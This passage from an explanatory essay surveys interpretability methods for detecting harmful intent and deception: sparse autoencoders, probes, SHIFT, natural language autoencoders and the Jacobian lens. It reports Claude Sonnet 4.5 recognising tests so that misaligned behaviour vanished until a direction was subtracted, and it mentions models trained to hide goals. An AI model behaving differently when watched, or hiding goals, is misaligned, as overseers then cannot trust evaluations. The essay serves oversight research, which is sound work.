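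Harmful intent may be a human judgement that a model does not have to represent as a single concept. "Weed" is a similar concept. It means a plant that grows where somebody does not want it, so a complete list of botanical traits would not include it. A classifier could still learn to recognise weeds in photographs, because gardeners mostly agree on which plants to pull up. In the same way, a linear probe could detect harmful intent by adding up traces of violence, secrecy, drugs and requests for instructions, even if the model had no concept that covered them all. In that case, better SAEs would not help to find a latent for harmful intent. Researchers would do better to look for the parts, write a rule that combines them, and test it on kinds of harm they had not examined.

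This last reading is easy to abuse, since one can explain away any missing latent by calling the concept composite. It needs a rule that works, not just a failed search. It also doesn't explain the information missing from the SAE's reconstruction, so at least some of the failure seems to come from the SAE itself.

### What Marks and Nanda disagree about

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, argued on social media about what the result means. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, had said he cares about using unsupervised methods to learn something new from models, not about SAEs in particular. Nanda replied that the initial hopes for SAEs were more ambitious. People wanted SAEs to find things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break activations down completely. He still considered SAEs promising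 for finding unexpected things, and said his team had tested the more ambitious hopes.

Marks disagreed that sparse probes test those hopes. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, he said, sparse probes might not generalise much better than linear probes. He thought the experiment instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts from a reasonable vocabulary. He thought this could have been true, although the arguments for it were somewhat weak. Since the hypothesis is not specifically about SAEs, he argued that its failure shows a limitation of interpretability in general, on a task where there had never been much reason to expect interpretability to help. He was disappointed with the practical tasks researchers had been choosing.

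Nanda answered that he had not changed his mind because of this experiment alone. Other practical tasks had also gone badly, including making models forget particular knowledge. Researchers had found many flaws in SAEs, such as absorption and missing concepts, and the few successes seemed contrived or were about discovery. But he maintained that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about and that the size of the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe matters. He would have been happy with a small gap. To him, a large one implies that the SAEs did not find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept in the model or because the SAEs are bad. His own team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

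Marks then argued that poor reconstruction and unclear latents count against SAEs specifically. When an obvious method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, he thinks the result should almost always lower our estimate of how much we need interpretability as a whole. He counts linear probes as such a method when researchers use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction they find. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind post, replied that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly. Marks also clarified that he objects only to experiments that restrict a probe to a small set of latents and do nothing else. He would consider the test fair if people used their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the probe may use.

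Even if an SAE separated concepts perfectly, a sparse probe on its latents could transfer worse to new kinds of harm than a linear probe on the model's activations. Suppose that the model has one direction for each of ten kinds of harm, that every two directions have a cosine of 0.6, and that each kind adds a vector of length 1. Suppose also that the SAE has one latent per kind, active only on that kind, and that the training prompts cover five kinds. A sparse probe selects those five latents and gives prompts of the other five kinds a score of zero. A linear probe along the average of the five training directions gives a score of about 0.82 to familiar kinds and 0.73 to unfamiliar ones. The linear probe transfers well because the directions overlap.

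Nanda could reply that this overlap is the concept of harm. The ten directions share a component, and an SAE that gave that component its own latent would have passed the test. So the disagreement is partly about what counts as a perfect decomposition. Marks has the stronger argument if the model uses the ten directions separately, but Nanda does if the model uses the shared component and the SAE missed it.

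### Enumerative safety

Some people wanted a complete decomposition for enumerative safety, a plan in which auditors would list every concept in a model and conclude that the model is safe if they found no dangerous ones. Marks later commented that he had not realised how many people were excited about SAEs as a step towards this plan, and that those people have good reason to feel let down.

Showing that a model has no dangerous concepts is much harder than finding one. Suppose a model has ten, and each independently has a 90% chance of appearing with a correct description in the sparse autoencoder's list of latents. An auditor will almost certainly find at least one, but the chance that all ten appear is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Even a complete list would not be enough to monitor the model, because a latent can be inactive on some instances of its concept, as the first-letter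 experiments showed.

The number of latents is another obstacle. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. At one minute per latent, checking them all would take one person about 280 working years. Language models can write and check descriptions of the latents much faster, but the guarantee then depends on how accurately they do it.

Marks never relied on such a list. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability is worth much more than a vague, approximate kind, and argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, the vague kind should be useful already. He treats SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering whose clusters have some connection to what the model computes. An auditor can use these clusters to find leads, but not to certify that nothing is left to find.

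### When nobody has labels

Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He sees most of the value in overseeing how a model reaches its answers when no available data isolate the part of the process that matters.

Researchers can collect the labelled examples of harmful intent that a linear probe needs, because people can usually tell whether a request is harmful. Real deception is harder to label. Marks gives the example of a model that might output either what it represents as correct or what it predicts people will consider correct.

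To see why labels fail here, let u be +1 if the model represents a statement as true and −1 if not, and let v be +1 or −1 depending on whether it represents people as believing the statement. Assume that the model is right about both. Then u = v on every statement that people judge correctly. Now consider a probe with the score

$$s = a\,u + (1 - a)\,v$$

When people label statements correctly, their labels can't distinguish a probe that follows the truth from one that follows what people believe, or a mix of the two. The truth and people's beliefs differ only on statements that people get wrong, and people cannot label those correctly. An SAE might help if it had separate latents for the truth and for what people believe, and a person could tell from their descriptions which was which.

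Marks and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT that uses latents in this way, and demonstrated it on gender bias. Suppose every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained to distinguish the professions will also learn to use gender, and no example in the data shows which of the two it should follow. In SHIFT, a person examines the latents the classifier depends on and removes those related to gender, so the classifier has to use what remains. Marks considers the removal more impressive than the discovery that gender mattered, because it requires no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. He knows of only one other technique that can do this, a type of network that makes its decisions through a set of named concepts.

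But a much simpler method, deleting gendered words such as "she" or "his" from the text, also does well on this task. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he expected, and he is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated one. He maintains that the argument for SHIFT still holds in principle. Deleting words would probably not help with deception, because nobody can list the words that reveal it. It would not help with harmful intent either, because a harmless request to count the words in a text can contain every word of a dangerous prompt.

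Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Researchers can, for example, train models to deceive in known ways and use them as labelled examples. But deception trained on purpose may look different inside a model from deception that arises on its own, so a probe trained on one could miss the other.

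The need for labels also limits what the test on harmful intent can show. Google DeepMind needed labelled prompts to get an objective score, and a linear probe trained on such prompts was always going to be a strong competitor. A better test of how well SAEs work without labels would have people build a detector from the descriptions of latents and use labels only to score it. In *AxBench*, which came close to this test, latents matched to a concept by description alone were often poor detectors of it. Without better descriptions, a lack of labels therefore does not automatically favour SAEs.

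### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Under the new strategy, each project should have a meaningful intermediate goal for AI safety and a proxy task, which is a measurable problem on today's models used to track progress towards that goal. Researchers should start with simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing, and turn to complex ones only when those fail.

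The team's main example is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same example to argue for research that people can check on current models.

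The team now says that its prediction about sparse probes seems to have been mostly false, and that in its SAE work it learned far more from proxy tasks than from improving reconstruction. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovery, but thinks that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

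This programme is a way of choosing methods and does not itself find concepts. The sparse-probe experiment on harmful intent is one of the case studies that shaped it, and for that task the programme supports using a linear probe. Its weakness is that most proxy tasks need a known right answer, which favours methods that learn from labels. Some of the team's tasks avoid this, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team also warns against trusting a proxy too much. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

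### New words for machine concepts

If a model's concepts differ from ours, labelling a latent "harmful intent" could mislead people even when the latent works fairly well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for such concepts. They argue that researchers are too ready to see familiar ideas in a network, and that a new word would remind them that the network's version is probably different. They also reject the hope of understanding a model by mapping all its parts, because such a map would be hard to scale and because neuroscientists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without coming to understand the worm.

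One method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model scored its own responses, and researchers trained a new word to capture what set the high-scoring ones apart. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" like this, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for responses that were "extremely not" like this. When asked for an "extremely not" response, Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds.

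In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to explain its new words, then replaced each word with the explanation to see whether the model behaved the same way. For a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers, Gemma produced the synonym "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the answers of Gemini, a different model. Few people would guess that "lack" has this meaning, so an explanation can capture what a word does to a model and still tell a human reader very little.

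Neither study tested harmful intent. The closest concept was refusal. The new word for it closed 95% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the refusals in the training data, while the explanation Gemma generated for the word closed 76%. But refusal is a property of the response rather than of what the user wants. The method also needs examples of each concept, 2,100 per word in the refusal experiment, so it does not solve the problem of missing labels. Researchers could still use it to test whether models have their own version of harmful intent, by training a word on requests that a model classifies as harmful and studying where the model's use of the word differs from the human labels.

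### Turning activations into text

Other researchers train language models to describe activations in words. Activation oracles, which Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4.6, are one example. *Activation Oracles* (2025) demonstrates the method on a model trained to make users guess the word "tree" without using the word itself. The oracle revealed both the goal and the word. This shows that an oracle can expose a hidden goal, but it doesn't measure how well oracles detect harmful requests. Oracles also depend on their training, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with both the usual conversational dataset and one of the training tasks.

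Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not need labelled activations for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to turn an activation h into a text z and a second model, R, to turn the text back into an activation. Together, the two models learn to minimise

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

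Both SAEs and NLAs aim to rebuild the activation, but an NLA uses ordinary language instead of latents. It therefore has no fixed list of units whose meanings someone must work out afterwards. The NLAs in the study explained between 60% and 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To make it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries of the text that produced each activation. The descriptions still contain many false details, so they recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and checking them by other means. This approach helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested a Russian-speaking user well before the response began, which led the team to faulty training data that paired English translations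 of prompts with responses still in the original language.

Themes may not be enough to recognise harmful intent. A question about explosives for a demolition course and one for an attack can share most of their themes and differ in a single claim. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether one published NLA can support such fine distinctions, though not on harm specifically. The NLA's description matched its activation better than descriptions from other conversations did in all 320 comparisons. When compared with a copy of itself in which one claim had been made false, the original description matched better only 60.2% of the time. This result, from 35 cases with a standard error of 6.7 points, is hard to distinguish from guessing. The NLA's second model did the matching and could compare each description with the real activation, which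 a human reviewer could not do.

Claims about what a model believes are even harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) mentioned testing more often when the model was being tested. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports more encouraging evidence from asking the model Qwen3-8B about properties of a text, such as the writer's age group or native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. NLAs can apparently bring out information that a model has but does not report.

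In their study of test recognition, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real conversations flagged for harmful content, but only as a comparison group. The nearest result on harmful behaviour comes from *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which NLAs detected emergent misalignment in finetuned models better than a method without access to activations, but not as well as the best existing methods for comparing models. To test NLAs on harmful intent directly, researchers could have an NLA describe the activation at the end of each of Google DeepMind's prompts, have a judge decide from the description alone whether the request was harmful, and compare the judge's accuracy with the linear probe's.

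### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, starts from the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how it works. Researchers calculate how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the model's final activations, both at that token and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

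$$\text{scores} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J h)\big)$$

Here W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token predictions. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, even if it does not output them this time.

Each word has its own direction, as a concept does in a linear probe, but the researchers do not need labelled prompts to find it. With the lens, they saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 detect a prompt injection, text designed to hijack a model, in some search results. They also found that after chat training, words about safety concerns can appear while a model is still reading the user's message. This is close to detecting harmful intent, but such examples do not show how many harmful or harmless requests bring up these words. Running the lens on Google DeepMind's prompts would give figures to compare with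 the linear probe's.

The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes "harmful intent". "Dangerous" might serve instead, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score longer phrases. The lens also picks out only a small set of concepts at any moment, and most of what a model represents lies outside that set, so it cannot supply the complete list that enumerative safety requires. It also depends on the model's concepts having names in its vocabulary, which Hewitt and colleagues doubt. If a model has its own version of harmful intent, the lens would presumably show the nearest human word, and a reader could easily mistake the model's concept for the human one.
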